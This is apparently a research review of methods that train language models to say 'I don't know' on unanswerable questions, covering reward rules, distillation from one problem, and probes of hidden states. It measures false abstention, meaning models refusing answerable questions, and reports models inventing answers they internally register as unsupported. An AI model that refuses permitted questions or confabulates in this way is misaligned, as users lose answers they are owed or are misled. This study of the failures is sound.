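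The scores give some reason to suspect the threshold. In three of the four models, abstention rose more on SelfAware than on either maths test. The 1.5B model gained 19 points on SelfAware's factual questions but only 4 and 1 on the maths tests, and it could hardly have transferred a skill from maths that it had not learned there. However, SelfAware's questions, such as one asking where all aliens are located, may be easier to recognize as unanswerable.

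Models can also decline most of these questions without special training. When Liang and colleagues gave models a prompt that allowed "I don't know", Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 71% of the unanswerable SelfAware questions and the 3B version declined 82%. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 9% after reinforcement learning on answerable problems, and 99% when the training included unanswerable ones. The prompts differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that reinforcement learning on answerable problems alone suppressed an ability the model already had, and that including unanswerable maths problems prevented this.

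In a follow-up, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) did measure performance on answerable factual questions, but they also trained on them. They combined SUM with TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and scored a right answer 1, a declined question 0.1 and a wrong answer 0. Declining therefore earns a higher expected reward than answering whenever the chance of being right is below 10%. One of their models, Qwen3-4B, went from 54% to 97% on SelfAware's unanswerable questions.

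The model presumably declined the trivia questions that were marked neither right nor wrong. Their share rose from almost nothing to 26% on TriviaQA, and from 27% to 85% on SimpleQA, a much harder set on which the model was rarely right. Wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 71% of the total to 13%, while right answers fell only from 2.7% to 1.8%, so the model was declining selectively. But because the training included trivia, this isn't evidence that it learned to do so from maths.

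### Training on questions about time

*When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used TimeQA, in which each question comes with a long passage and has an answer that depends on a date. One question asks who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. She was not married in those years, but GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, her husband from 1968 to 1974. In the easier of TimeQA's two sets, 12.4% of the training questions are unanswerable.

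The team trained some models by supervised fine-tuning on the questions and answers. They fine-tuned others on step-by-step reasoning written by OpenAI's o1, then trained them with reinforcement learning. The model received up to 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for correctly replying "No Answer", and 0 for declining to answer an answerable question or answering an unanswerable one. It also got half a point for following the required format.

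The team tested whether the models' abstention carried over to three other datasets. SQuAD 2.0 is the closest to TimeQA, because its unanswerable questions also lack an answer in the passage. HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a text, and MMLU, which has exam questions from 57 subjects, are both multiple-choice. In these two datasets, the team made 12% of the questions unanswerable by deleting the right option, and deleted a wrong option from the rest so that every question had three options.

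Zhou and colleagues report counts of right and wrong abstentions. The table shows these as percentages, with correct abstention first and false abstention second. The percentages for HellaSwag and MMLU are based on an assumed total of 2,000 questions each, since 240 questions, or 12%, are unanswerable. All the trained models in the table learned from the easier TimeQA set.

| Model | SQuAD 2.0 | HellaSwag | MMLU |
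|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, before training | 83% / 71% | 15% / 15% | 8% / 6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, supervised | 69% / 45% | 18% / 9% | 12% / 8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reinforcement learning | 0.7% / 0.3% | 2.1% / 0.1% | 3.3% / 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 13% / 1% | 3% / 3% | 7% / 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 69% / 22% | 14% / 8% | 17% / 5% |

Supervised training made the 7B model decline far more of SQuAD's unanswerable questions, 69% instead of 13%, but it also declined more of the answerable ones, 22% instead of 1%. Under the bell-curve assumption, estimated AUROC rose only from 0.78 to 0.81, so most of the change came from a lower threshold for declining. Estimated AUROC also rose from 0.52 to 0.60 on HellaSwag and from 0.60 to 0.69 on MMLU. None of the three gains is clearly larger than sampling error, although AUROC rose on every dataset.

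In the 1.5B model, supervised training had the opposite effect on the threshold for SQuAD. The untrained model had declined 71% of the answerable questions, and training reduced abstention on both answerable and unanswerable questions. The model's AUROC rose from about 0.61 to 0.67. Supervised training therefore improved discrimination slightly on new tasks, but it also shifted the threshold substantially, in a direction that depended on where the model started. Training on the harder TimeQA questions helped less, and left discrimination on HellaSwag close to guessing in both models.

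Reinforcement learning nearly eliminated abstention outside TimeQA. The 1.5B model declined 2,737 questions across the three tests before training and 30 afterwards. In one example, the model read that the Netherlands often uses the Bowl of Hygieia as a symbol of pharmacy. When asked which country no longer uses it, the model answered "Netherlands".

Zhou and colleagues describe the trained model as overconfident, and its threshold for abstaining was too high. But of the few abstentions that remained on the two multiple-choice tests, 13 out of 15 were correct, though only 12% of the questions were unanswerable. The model had therefore kept some ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The version trained on harder TimeQA questions did no better than chance, with 3 correct abstentions out of 19.

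The reinforcement-learning model wasn't very good at abstaining on TimeQA either. On the easier set, it declined 38% of the unanswerable questions and 9% of the answerable ones. When the team raised the share of unanswerable questions in training to 50%, the resulting model declined all 2,866 test questions. Neither model is a good test of whether recognition transfers, since the first had learned only a little of it and the second declined everything.

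### Rewarding a model for naming what is missing

A lower threshold for abstaining can make a model say "I don't know" more often, but it can't help the model identify which fact is missing. Liang and colleagues rewarded abstaining and explaining the problem separately when they trained Abstain-R1, a model based on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For an unanswerable question, saying "I don't know" earns 0.3 points, and correctly explaining what is missing or wrong earns another 0.7. A second model compares each explanation with a reference explanation. For an answerable question, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and "I don't know" earns −1.

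Training had two stages. Liang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 4,600 worked examples from AbstentionBench, covering eight domains. They then used reinforcement learning on SUM's maths problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. The main test has about 2,900 questions from the same eight domains:

| Domain | Correct abstention, before → after | False abstention, before → after |
|---|---|---|
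| Maths | 6% → 69% | 5% → 0.4% |
| Biology | 20% → 82% | 34% → 25% |
| Social bias | 10% → 98% | 34% → 21% |
| Fact-checking | 12% → 73% | 47% → 50% |
| Reading comprehension | 3% → 76% | 24% → 29% |
| World knowledge | 21% → 59% | 22% → 39% |
| Medicine | 0% → 53% | 5% → 11% |
| Ethics | 8% → 31% | 0% → 8% |

Correct abstention rose by more than false abstention in every domain, so a lower threshold for abstaining can't alone explain the results. Overall, the model declined 68% of the unanswerable questions, and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, graded its explanation as correct in 81% of those cases. These grades matched human ones on 86 of 100 sampled explanations.

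These results provide little evidence about transfer, however, because the first stage of training had already covered all eight domains. Three sets of multiple-choice questions that the team kept out of training are a better test, and their results are mixed. On PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure people and things, correct abstention rose from 36% to 61% and false abstention only from 9% to 12%. On questions about Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India, correct abstention rose from 40% to 46% and false abstention rose by a similar amount, from 35% to 39%. On MMLU, correct abstention stayed at 15% while false abstention fell from 5% to 3%. The model also declined 91% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions, up from 82%, but Liang and colleagues again left out the answerable ones.

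#### A version trained only on maths

The best evidence of transfer comes from a version trained only on SUM's maths problems, without the first stage. On the eight-domain test, it declined 65% of unanswerable questions, up from 9% before training, and its false abstention rate fell from 19% to 13%.

Liang and colleagues don't report the maths-only version's results by domain, but the overall figures limit what they could be. The full model's domain scores imply that maths makes up about a third of the test. The maths-only version declined 65% of all unanswerable questions, so even if it declined every unanswerable maths problem, it must have declined at least about 49% of those in other domains. Even if all its false abstentions were outside maths, it declined at most about 18% of the answerable questions there. Before training, the model declined 11% of the unanswerable questions outside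 maths and 26% of the answerable ones.

Training on maths alone made the model better at abstaining on other subjects, without making it decline answerable questions more often. The SelfAware results couldn't show this. But the figures from before training may be misleading. The untrained model declined a smaller share of unanswerable questions than of answerable ones, which is worse than guessing. The test counts "I don't know" only if the model puts it inside a particular formatting command. The untrained model may have pointed out problems with unanswerable questions without using that command, and training could have taught it to use it.

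Two other results suggest that the 3B model already had much of the ability. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without any abstention training, declined about 51% of unanswerable and 19% of answerable questions outside maths, almost exactly the limits for the maths-only 3B model. The untrained 3B model also improved greatly when its prompt included five worked examples from the maths training set, only one of them unanswerable. It then declined 59% of unanswerable questions across the eight domains, and three-quarters of those abstentions came with a correct explanation of what was missing or wrong. The single unanswerable example is more likely to have shown the model that it should mention gaps than to have taught it to find them in medical questions.

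By contrast, only 13% of the maths-only version's correct abstentions included a correct explanation. It may still have recognized what was missing more often than that. Liang and colleagues note that the model judging explanations during training was very strict, so a model that started without worked examples would seldom have earned the extra 0.7 points.

### Why the results differ

The three experiments differ in nearly every respect that could matter:

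| | Shi and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of models given reinforcement learning | 1.5B to 8B | 0.5B and 1.5B | 3B |
| Fine-tuning immediately beforehand | None | Reasoning about TimeQA questions | Worked examples in eight domains, about half unanswerable in most |
| Unanswerable share in reinforcement learning | 10% | 12.4% | About 30% |
| Points for a right answer | 1 | Up to 2 | 1 |
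| Points for correct abstention | 1 | 1 | 0.3, or 1 with a correct explanation |
| Points for false abstention | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Tests outside the training data | Unanswerable questions only | Both kinds | Both kinds, except SelfAware |

The reward rules imply different thresholds for declining to answer. As before, let u be the probability that a question is unanswerable and q the chance of solving it if it is answerable. Under the rule that Shi and colleagues used, declining scores higher on average than answering once u exceeds q/(1 + q). Zhou and colleagues doubled the reward for a right answer, which raises the threshold to 2q/(1 + 2q). Under Liang and colleagues' rule, answering scores (1 − u)q on average and declining scores cu − (1 − u), where c is 1 with a correct explanation and 0.3 without one. Declining therefore scores higher once u exceeds (1 + q)/(1 + q + c).

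| Reward rule | Cut-off for easy questions (q = 0.9) | Cut-off for hard questions (q = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Liang and colleagues, correct explanation | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Liang and colleagues, no correct explanation | 0.86 | 0.80 |

This fits the contrast between the maths and TimeQA experiments, since the rule that favoured answering produced the overconfident model. But the reward can't be the whole explanation, because Liang and colleagues' rule discourages abstention even more and their model still abstained often.

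The penalty for false abstention does have a strong effect when everything else stays the same. Liang and colleagues also trained a version of Abstain-R1 without it. That version declined 82% of unanswerable questions, compared with 68% with the penalty, and 36% of answerable ones, compared with 20%. Both pairs of rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.82, so removing the penalty lowered the model's threshold for declining without changing how well it told the two kinds of question apart.

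The maths and TimeQA experiments disagree much less when the models compared are the same size. With 10% unanswerable problems, the 1.5B model in the maths experiment learned almost nothing about abstaining on maths. Zhou and colleagues used a similar share, 12.4%, and applied reinforcement learning only to models of this size or smaller. The maths experiment succeeded with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. However, one of the 1.5B models was a maths specialist and the other a general assistant. Liang and colleagues showed that 3 billion parameters can be enough with a larger share of unanswerable problems. Nobody has tried reinforcement learning on TimeQA with a 7B model, which would be the obvious way to separate the effect of size from that of the questions.

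Training before reinforcement learning may also affect how often a model abstains. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports on models that search for information before answering. One model declined 52% of questions after reinforcement learning from scratch with unanswerable questions included. When fine-tuned first, the same model answered the unanswerable questions anyway. Shi and colleagues likewise started directly with reinforcement learning and got cautious models, while Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned first and got an overconfident one. Abstain-R1 also began with fine-tuning, but its examples included many demonstrations of abstention, so the content of the fine-tuning may matter more than whether it is done at all.

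**Kinds of gap.** SUM's five edits expose a model to several ways a question can go wrong, whereas TimeQA mostly teaches it to check dates against a passage. More varied examples might produce a more general habit of checking. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the choice of examples affects how far abstention spreads. The researchers identified the fine-tuning examples with the most influence on questions with unknown answers and questions with false premises, then replaced the responses in 2.5% of the training data with abstentions. Correct abstention rose most on those two kinds of question. On questions with underspecified context, the method was often less effective than rewriting the responses to randomly chosen examples, which had a broader effect. This looks more like separate skills than one capability, though the researchers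 had deliberately chosen examples that would affect the first two kinds of question.

Differences between the tests may explain much of the remaining disagreement. Shi and colleagues scored their models only on unanswerable factual questions, many of which models readily decline if the prompt allows it. Zhou and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with the right option removed, which a model can recognize as unanswerable only if it knows enough to reject all three remaining options. A model that fails may lack that knowledge, or it may just tend to choose an option. If Zhou and colleagues had scored their 7B model's supervised SQuAD results on unanswerable questions alone, those results would have supported the opposite conclusion.

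## Training on a single problem with a missing premise

A few worked examples in the prompt got Liang and colleagues' untrained 3B model to point out missing information it had been ignoring. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, made a similar change permanent by training models for ten steps on one maths problem. They then tested the models on maths, history and graduate-level science.

In the original problem, a caller at a payphone pays $0.25 a minute for the first 16 minutes and $0.20 a minute after that, so a 36-minute call costs $8. The training version leaves out the sentence with the first rate. It starts with the price drop after 16 minutes, and the question is still what the call would cost.

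### How the training works

The method is a form of *distillation*, in which a student model is trained to imitate a teacher. Here the teacher is a frozen copy of the student. Its prompt, unlike the student's, includes an instruction to answer if the given information is sufficient and to abstain if it isn't.

At each step, the student generates 32 responses to the payphone problem. Given the problem, the instruction and the student's response, the teacher assigns a probability to each possible next word at every position in the response. Training then adjusts the student's weights to bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher generates no text, and the student is never told that the problem is unanswerable.

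The quantity that training reduces is the average disagreement per word:

L = average over responses of (1/T) Σₜ Dₜ

Dₜ = Σᵥ p(v | x, s) · log [ p(v | x, s) / p₀(v | c, x, s) ]

Here x is the problem, c is the instruction, s is the response up to position t, and v is a possible next word. p is the student's probability and p₀ is the frozen teacher's. Dividing by the response length T stops long, circular responses from dominating.

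Suppose the student has just written that the first rate is missing. It gives a 70% chance to making an assumption next and 30% to stopping, while the teacher gives 20% and 80%. The disagreement at that point is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.2) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.8), or about 0.58. The disagreement is zero wherever the two models give the same probabilities. The average for the payphone problem was only 0.043 before training, so the models' probabilities must have been close on most words.

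### Results in three subjects

The test has 404 unanswerable and 340 answerable questions. Of these, 320 are maths problems that, like the payphone problem, come from the collection Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) built for *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*. The other 424 come from AbstentionBench. The table compares four versions of each model: untrained, untrained with the teacher's instruction in the prompt, trained for one pass over a mixed set of 1,120 problems, and trained on the payphone problem alone. The trained models did not get the instruction during the test.

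| Model | Version | Correct abstention | False abstention | Accuracy on answerable questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Untrained | 53.5% | 0.3% | 84.7% | 67.7% |
| | With instruction | 69.6% | 0.6% | 82.6% | 75.5% |
| | 1,120 problems | 67.1% | 0.3% | 85.3% | 75.4% |
| | One problem | 64.1% | 0.3% | 83.8% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Untrained | 47.0% | 0.0% | 90.6% | 66.9% |
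| | With instruction | 74.8% | 0.6% | 90.3% | 81.9% |
| | 1,120 problems | 76.7% | 0.9% | 90.0% | 82.8% |
| | One problem | 86.1% | 3.2% | 87.1% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained | 47.8% | 0.0% | 92.1% | 68.0% |
| | With instruction | 78.7% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 83.9% |
| | 1,120 problems | 79.0% | 0.3% | 91.5% | 84.7% |
| | One problem | 85.9% | 2.6% | 89.1% | 87.4% |

In the 4B model, training on one problem produced 158 more correct abstentions and 11 more false ones. The model also gave 12 fewer right answers, so false abstention could account for nearly all of the lost accuracy. Its responses to unanswerable questions became less than half as long.

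The 1.7B model reached 80.4% overall after four steps but then fell to 73.1%, below its score with the instruction alone. Li and Gu attribute the decline to growing caution. However, the model's final rate of false abstention was no higher than before training, so the more likely cause is that it abstained less often when it should have.

These totals mostly reflect maths, which makes up 325 of the 404 unanswerable questions. The rest are 39 history questions from MMLU and 40 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. On the GPQA questions, the 4B model's rate of correct abstention nearly tripled to 72.5%, and the 8B model's reached 67.5%.

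A lower threshold for abstaining could not have produced the science result unless the model could also tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The 4B model made 11 false abstentions in the whole test. Even if all 11 were among the 40 answerable GPQA questions, it would have declined 27.5% of those, compared with 72.5% of the unanswerable ones. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, these rates correspond to an AUROC of 0.80. The AUROC would be higher if some of the false abstentions were in other subjects.

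### Which examples work

Li and Gu trained the 4B model separately on each of 17 inputs, for ten steps each time. One input was the payphone problem with the missing sentence restored. Five were short templates that contain no mathematics. In one of these, an unobserved condition triggers an alert in an unnamed system, and the question is which fault was responsible. Another was just "Please provide a clear and concise answer to a general question", with no question supplied.

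Li and Gu took six inputs from a ranking of 599 unanswerable maths problems by how much the student and teacher disagreed before training, with two from the top, two from the middle and two from the bottom. The top and middle pairs worked well, averaging 83.2% and 81.9% overall, but the bottom pair averaged 67.5%, about the same as the untrained model. Their explanation is that the bottom two problems are so intricate that even the teacher hesitates to call them unanswerable.

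A simpler explanation is that both problems have an answer. In one, the second angle of a triangle is twice the smallest and the third is three times the smallest, so the angles are 30, 60 and 90 degrees. In the other, someone finds 53 coins and can then share all their coins, more than 200, equally among eight bags. The smallest possible total is 208, so the smallest possible number before the find is 155. Fan and colleagues define a missing premise as one whose removal leaves a problem without exactly one valid answer. Neither problem fits that definition, so the teacher had good reason not to abstain.

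The 17 inputs divide cleanly when those two problems are counted as answerable. The table gives accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions combined, for the whole test and for the three subjects taken from AbstentionBench.

| Training input | Whole test | Maths | History | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Information missing** | | | | |
| Payphone problem | 86.6% | 93.2% | 74.4% | 58.8% |
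| Four other maths problems | 81.7–83.9% | 83.1–87.6% | 67.9–73.1% | 57.5–61.3% |
| Five templates without maths, average | 80.7% | 79.5% | 77.7% | 64.2% |
| Request with no question | 83.2% | 88.7% | 82.1% | 70.0% |
| **Nothing missing** | | | | |
| Payphone problem, sentence restored | 66.1% | 65.4% | 52.6% | 35.0% |
| Five other answerable inputs | 66.7–74.3% | 69.2–80.5% | 57.7–61.5% | 36.2–50.0% |

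Models trained on any input with missing information did better in both history and science than models trained on any complete input. This is the study's best evidence that the models learned something specifically about missing information. Restoring one sentence to the payphone problem removed the whole gain, although the two versions share their subject and nearly all their wording.

The payphone problem scored higher overall than any other input, so it probably overstates what one typical example would do. It also weakens the case for Li and Gu's method of choosing examples by initial disagreement. That measure perfectly predicted the order of the six ranked problems' results, but the payphone problem ranked only 541st of the 599, and adding it lowers the rank correlation from 1.00 to 0.64. The measure seems useful mainly for screening out problems that can actually be answered.

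Training on one of the answerable inputs, a problem about two people picking apples, did raise the 4B model's rate of correct abstention on unanswerable questions, from 47.0% to 60.9%. The teacher's instruction may prompt the teacher to check whether a problem gives enough information even when it does, and the student could have copied some of that checking. But the improvement was mostly in maths. On history and science questions, the model did no better than after training on other answerable inputs.

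The training example's subject also seems to have mattered a little. The payphone problem gave the best results in maths, while the templates, on average, and the empty request did better in history and science. After training on the empty request, the model abstained on only four of ten formulas with undefined variables, compared with all ten after the payphone problem. A shared component plus some subject-specific ones would produce this pattern, but the advantages in history and science are three to nine questions each.

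### Why one example is enough

Part of the answer is that the training method can work with very little data in other tasks too. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, trained a 1.5B student to imitate a version of itself that had received further maths training. The student's average score on three maths tests rose from 59.1 to 69.8 with about 17,000 problems, and to 68.5 with only one. Training on an empty message instead of a problem worked nearly as well as the full set, and so did training on ordinary conversations, almost none of them about maths.

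Fu and colleagues attribute this to the range of what the student writes. Even one problem leads the student through many different lines of reasoning, and the teacher provides a correction at every word. The training input mainly has to lead the student to write something where the teacher would do something different. By this account, the payphone problem can work without containing a general lesson about missing information, because the instruction changes the teacher's behaviour on that problem and the student learns to behave as if it had the instruction too.

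Developers had already used distillation in this way. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes training small models to follow medical and safety instructions without having them in the prompt. Such training may help partly by making a model more certain about the next word, without adding any knowledge. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) suggests this explanation for gains from distilling generic instructions, and Li and Gu's student models did become much less uncertain as training went on.

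The breadth of the result therefore depends on the instruction, which already improved abstention across the test without any training. Training on 1,120 mixed problems brought the 4B and 8B models to roughly the level they reached with the instruction. Training on the payphone problem took them further, probably because the teacher's corrections on that problem nearly all favour abstaining. Li and Gu also trained the 4B model on 672 problems, all labelled unanswerable, and correct abstention rose to 83.4%.

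The 4B model distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions about equally well with the instruction and after training on one problem. Its abstention rates correspond to AUROCs of about 0.99 and 0.98 respectively, and the difference rests on too few false abstentions to matter. Even the untrained model may have done about as well. It made no false abstentions on 340 answerable questions, which is unlikely if its true rate was above 0.9%. Together with its 47.0% correct abstention rate, this implies an AUROC of about 0.95 or higher. The model already separated the two kinds of question well, and training lowered its threshold for abstaining.

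Whether the lower threshold is an improvement depends on how often questions are unanswerable, and in this test 54% are. If the rates in the first table stayed the same, the 4B model trained on one problem would be more accurate than the one trained on 1,120 only if at least 24% of questions were unanswerable. It would be more accurate than the untrained model if at least about 8% were.

### What changed inside the model

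Li and Gu looked for the same division between recognition and abstention in the 4B model's hidden states. They fitted probes to the untrained model on 81 maths problems and tested them on 84 others. The AUROC averaged 0.957 across the model's 36 layers. The same probes, without refitting, scored 0.955 on the trained model. Training had barely changed the information that distinguishes the two kinds of problem, although it had changed the model's behaviour a great deal.

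The probe figures are weaker evidence of recognition than they appear. The averages come from the end of the model's reasoning, just before its final response. By then, the model has often written that something is missing, so the probes could be detecting that written conclusion. And because all the problems were mathematical, the probes can't show whether the model represents a missing number and a missing historical passage in the same way.

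The written reasoning provides a more direct test. A judge, a separate language model, read the reasoning for each of the 404 unanswerable questions without seeing the final response, and decided whether the reasoning explicitly identified a gap. Li and Gu then counted how often the 4B model answered anyway:

| Training steps | Gap identified in the reasoning | Answered anyway | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
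| 0 | 316 | 135 | 42.7% |
| 2 | 342 | 52 | 15.2% |
| 5 | 350 | 30 | 8.6% |
| 10 | 356 | 16 | 4.5% |

In one problem, John goes to physical therapy for six weeks at $125 an hour, but the number and length of his sessions are missing. The untrained model wrote that there wasn't enough information, reasoned that the user probably expected a number, and answered $750 by assuming one hour a week. The trained model considered the same assumption and rejected it. The untrained model's response did state its assumption, so some of its failures may be less serious than they sound.

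Li and Gu conclude that training left recognition intact and repaired the step from recognition to abstention. That is mostly right, but the model also identified gaps more often after training, in 356 cases instead of 316. Of the roughly 160 correct abstentions it gained, about 120 came from no longer answering after it had identified a gap, and about 40 came with newly identified gaps.

Some of those may not be new either. On one science question, the untrained model wrote that the question didn't specify which system it was about, yet the judge recorded no recognition. If the trained model states such doubts more firmly, the judge may record recognition where it didn't before.

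Li and Gu also compared *gradients*, the changes to a model's weights that would reduce the loss fastest. They measured how closely pairs of gradients point in the same direction, where 1 means exactly the same and 0 means unrelated. The payphone problem's gradient scored 0.81 with the gradient for a batch of unanswerable problems that the model had not trained on. The version with the sentence restored scored 0.52, so it also pushed the model partly in that direction. The payphone gradient was almost unrelated to one for solving problems correctly (0.05) and one for refusing dangerous requests (−0.03). Consistent with this, training did not weaken the model's safety behaviour. The trained model refused 98.4% of 64 harmful requests, up from 93.8%, and none of 64 harmless ones.

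### New subjects, but the same ground

The experiment is strong evidence that abstention can transfer across subjects. It does not test whether abstention transfers to questions that are unanswerable for a different reason, because the history and science questions, like the payphone problem, are missing a premise. Kirichenko and colleagues made the maths and science questions by deleting the facts given before each question. They probably did the same for history, since many of MMLU's history questions refer to a document quoted before them.

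The payphone problem was made with almost exactly the same edit. Its first sentence was removed, so "that price" no longer refers to anything. Similarly, one of the science questions asks "What is its oscillation frequency?" without naming a system. The untrained 4B model guessed that the question was about magnetic resonance and chose an answer, while the trained one abstained. The model could use a reference to something missing as a clue in any subject, without working out what an answer would require. It can't be the only clue, because the question about John's therapy has no such reference and the trained model still abstained.

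None of the test sets consists of questions with false premises, questions that nobody can answer, or questions about facts the model never learned. AbstentionBench has datasets for the first two, so running the trained models on them would be an easy next step. MediQ's medical questions, which lack all patient information, would also be useful, because they are unanswerable for the same reason as the payphone problem but are about a different subject.

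The results count against the idea that a model has to learn to abstain separately in each subject. They don't show that recognition is one capability, because they fit just as well with a model that recognizes missing information separately in each subject but decides whether to withhold an answer in the same way across subjects. In that case, training on the payphone problem would raise abstention in any subject where the model could already recognize the gap.

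Li and Gu note that the method works only if the teacher already abstains, at least some of the time, when its prompt allows it. If neither the teacher nor the student detects the missing premise, they will give the same invented answer and training will have nothing to correct. For such cases, Li and Gu suggest a stronger teacher or a way to look up facts. They tested only Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. In preliminary trials, models with a different internal design (*linear attention*) were more sensitive to the size of each training step.

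## Detectors trained on passages that lack the answer

Li and Gu tested their probes only on maths problems, and they read the hidden states after the model had finished reasoning. Researchers working on reading comprehension have avoided both limitations. They build a detector on one dataset, test it on several others, and read the hidden state no later than the first word of the response. Most of the unanswerable questions are unanswerable for the same reason, which is that the passage doesn't contain the answer.

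### Information the models had but didn't use

This line of work began with *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether a model registers that the answer is missing even when it invents one. The team used three datasets. SQuAD 2.0 already includes unanswerable questions written by people. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, each with a relevant article. To make a search unanswerable, the team paired it with the paragraph closest in meaning among those that annotators had not marked as containing the answer. MuSiQue's questions require facts from several paragraphs, and the unanswerable versions replace at least one of the needed paragraphs with a similar but unhelpful one.

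The team gave these questions to three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters. For each model and dataset, they fitted a probe to 800 hidden states from the last layer at the first word of the response. They scored the probes and the models' own responses by *F1*, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). The table gives the range across the three models. The last column gives the F1 of a detector that calls every question unanswerable, calculated from the number of questions of each kind.

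| Dataset | Responses, standard prompt | Responses, prompt mentions unanswerable questions | Probe, standard prompt | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 37–46% | 85–92% | 83–90% | 67% |
| Natural Questions | 6–22% | 84–86% | 86–87% | 82% |
| MuSiQue | 7–17% | 54–75% | 76–78% | 57% |

With the standard prompt, the models tried to answer nearly every question in Natural Questions and MuSiQue, yet every probe scored above 75%. Mentioning unanswerable questions in the prompt raised the models' own F1 by as much as 80 points but barely changed most of the probes' scores. The hidden states already contained information about whether a question was answerable, and the prompt mainly affected whether the models acted on it.

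The probe scores for Natural Questions are less impressive than they look, because 69% of the test questions there are unanswerable and flagging every question as unanswerable scores 82%. The team's first transfer results have the same problem. A probe trained on one dataset did worse on the other two, but still much better than a probe reading the model's input layer, where the words have not yet been combined. The input-layer probes are a weak baseline, since they scored between 15% and 48%, lower than flagging every question would have. Kamiński and colleagues later replicated the transfer between SQuAD and MuSiQue on six newer models using AUROC, which flagging every question can't inflate.

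Slobodkin and colleagues also checked whether one model used this information. They edited the model's hidden state at the first word to remove everything a linear probe could use to detect answerability. The model's F1 for abstention on SQuAD fell from 50% to 31%. The share of answerable questions it got exactly right also fell, from 87% to 82%, so the removal did some general damage, but it affected abstention more.

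### A direction chosen for its effect on the model

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2026, first released in September 2025), Lavi, Milo and Geva looked for a detector that would transfer better. They used Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and added a fourth dataset, RepLiQA, whose questions are about invented documents, so a model can't answer them from memory.

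A chat model's input ends with a few formatting symbols between the user's message and the response. At each layer and each of these positions, the team computed a direction v by subtracting the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones. They used 1,200 questions from a single dataset, half of them unanswerable. This gave one candidate direction for every combination of layer and position, and the team chose between them by steering. The prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage didn't contain the answer. They added each candidate to the hidden state and measured how strongly it pushed the model towards "un", the first piece of that word:

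ψ = average over questions of log [ p(un) / (1 − p(un)) ]

For example, increasing the probability of "un" from 10% to 50% raises this quantity from −2.2 to 0. The candidate with the highest ψ became the detector. It came from layer 16 of 32 in Llama for all four datasets, and from layer 26 or 27 of 48 in Gemma.

Using the detector doesn't require steering. A question's score is the projection of its unmodified hidden state onto the direction:

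s = h · v̂

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1. The detector flags a question as unanswerable if s exceeds a threshold τ. The team chose τ on 800 further questions to minimize

√[(1 − T)² + F²]

where T is the share of unanswerable questions flagged and F is the share of answerable ones flagged. A perfect detector would have T = 1 and F = 0.

For comparison, Lavi and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier on hidden states, as in the 2023 work. On the dataset it was trained on, the classifier had slightly higher recall than the direction, about 87% against 83%. On the other datasets, the classifier's recall fell by an average of 30.2 percentage points and the direction's by 7.4.

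Recall exaggerates the difference because it ignores answerable questions. With the threshold from SQuAD, Llama's direction flagged 98% of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions, but also 84% of the answerable ones. A better measure is *macro-averaged F1*, which averages the F1 scores for the two kinds of question. In the published figures, macro-averaged F1 falls by about 20 points for the classifier and about 12 for the direction when they are applied to a new dataset. The direction still transfers better, possibly because it is only a difference of averages, whereas the classifier has thousands of adjustable weights that can fit quirks of its training questions.

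### What carries over to a new dataset

Most of the direction's remaining loss comes from the threshold. When Lavi and colleagues kept the direction but chose a new threshold on questions from the new dataset, its macro-averaged F1 was, on average, within 2.6 points of the score for a direction derived from that dataset. The table shows results for two of Llama's directions. Each cell gives the share of unanswerable questions flagged, then the share of answerable ones. The AUROC is estimated from the rates after the threshold was reset, under the bell-curve assumption used earlier.

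| Direction from | Tested on | Original threshold | Reset threshold | Estimated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | SQuAD | 80% / 15% | Not needed | 0.91 |
| SQuAD | RepLiQA | 91% / 7% | 92% / 9% | 0.97 |
| SQuAD | Natural Questions | 85% / 33% | 79% / 24% | 0.86 |
| SQuAD | MuSiQue | 98% / 84% | 77% / 23% | 0.85 |
| MuSiQue | MuSiQue | 78% / 24% | Not needed | 0.85 |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD | 19% / 0.4% | 78% / 13% | 0.91 |
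| MuSiQue | RepLiQA | 37% / 0.1% | 91% / 9% | 0.97 |
| MuSiQue | Natural Questions | 28% / 3% | 75% / 21% | 0.85 |

At its original threshold, the MuSiQue direction misses four out of five unanswerable SQuAD questions. After the threshold is reset, it separates answerable from unanswerable SQuAD questions as well as SQuAD's own direction does. The estimated AUROC depends on which dataset the questions come from, and hardly at all on which dataset the direction came from.

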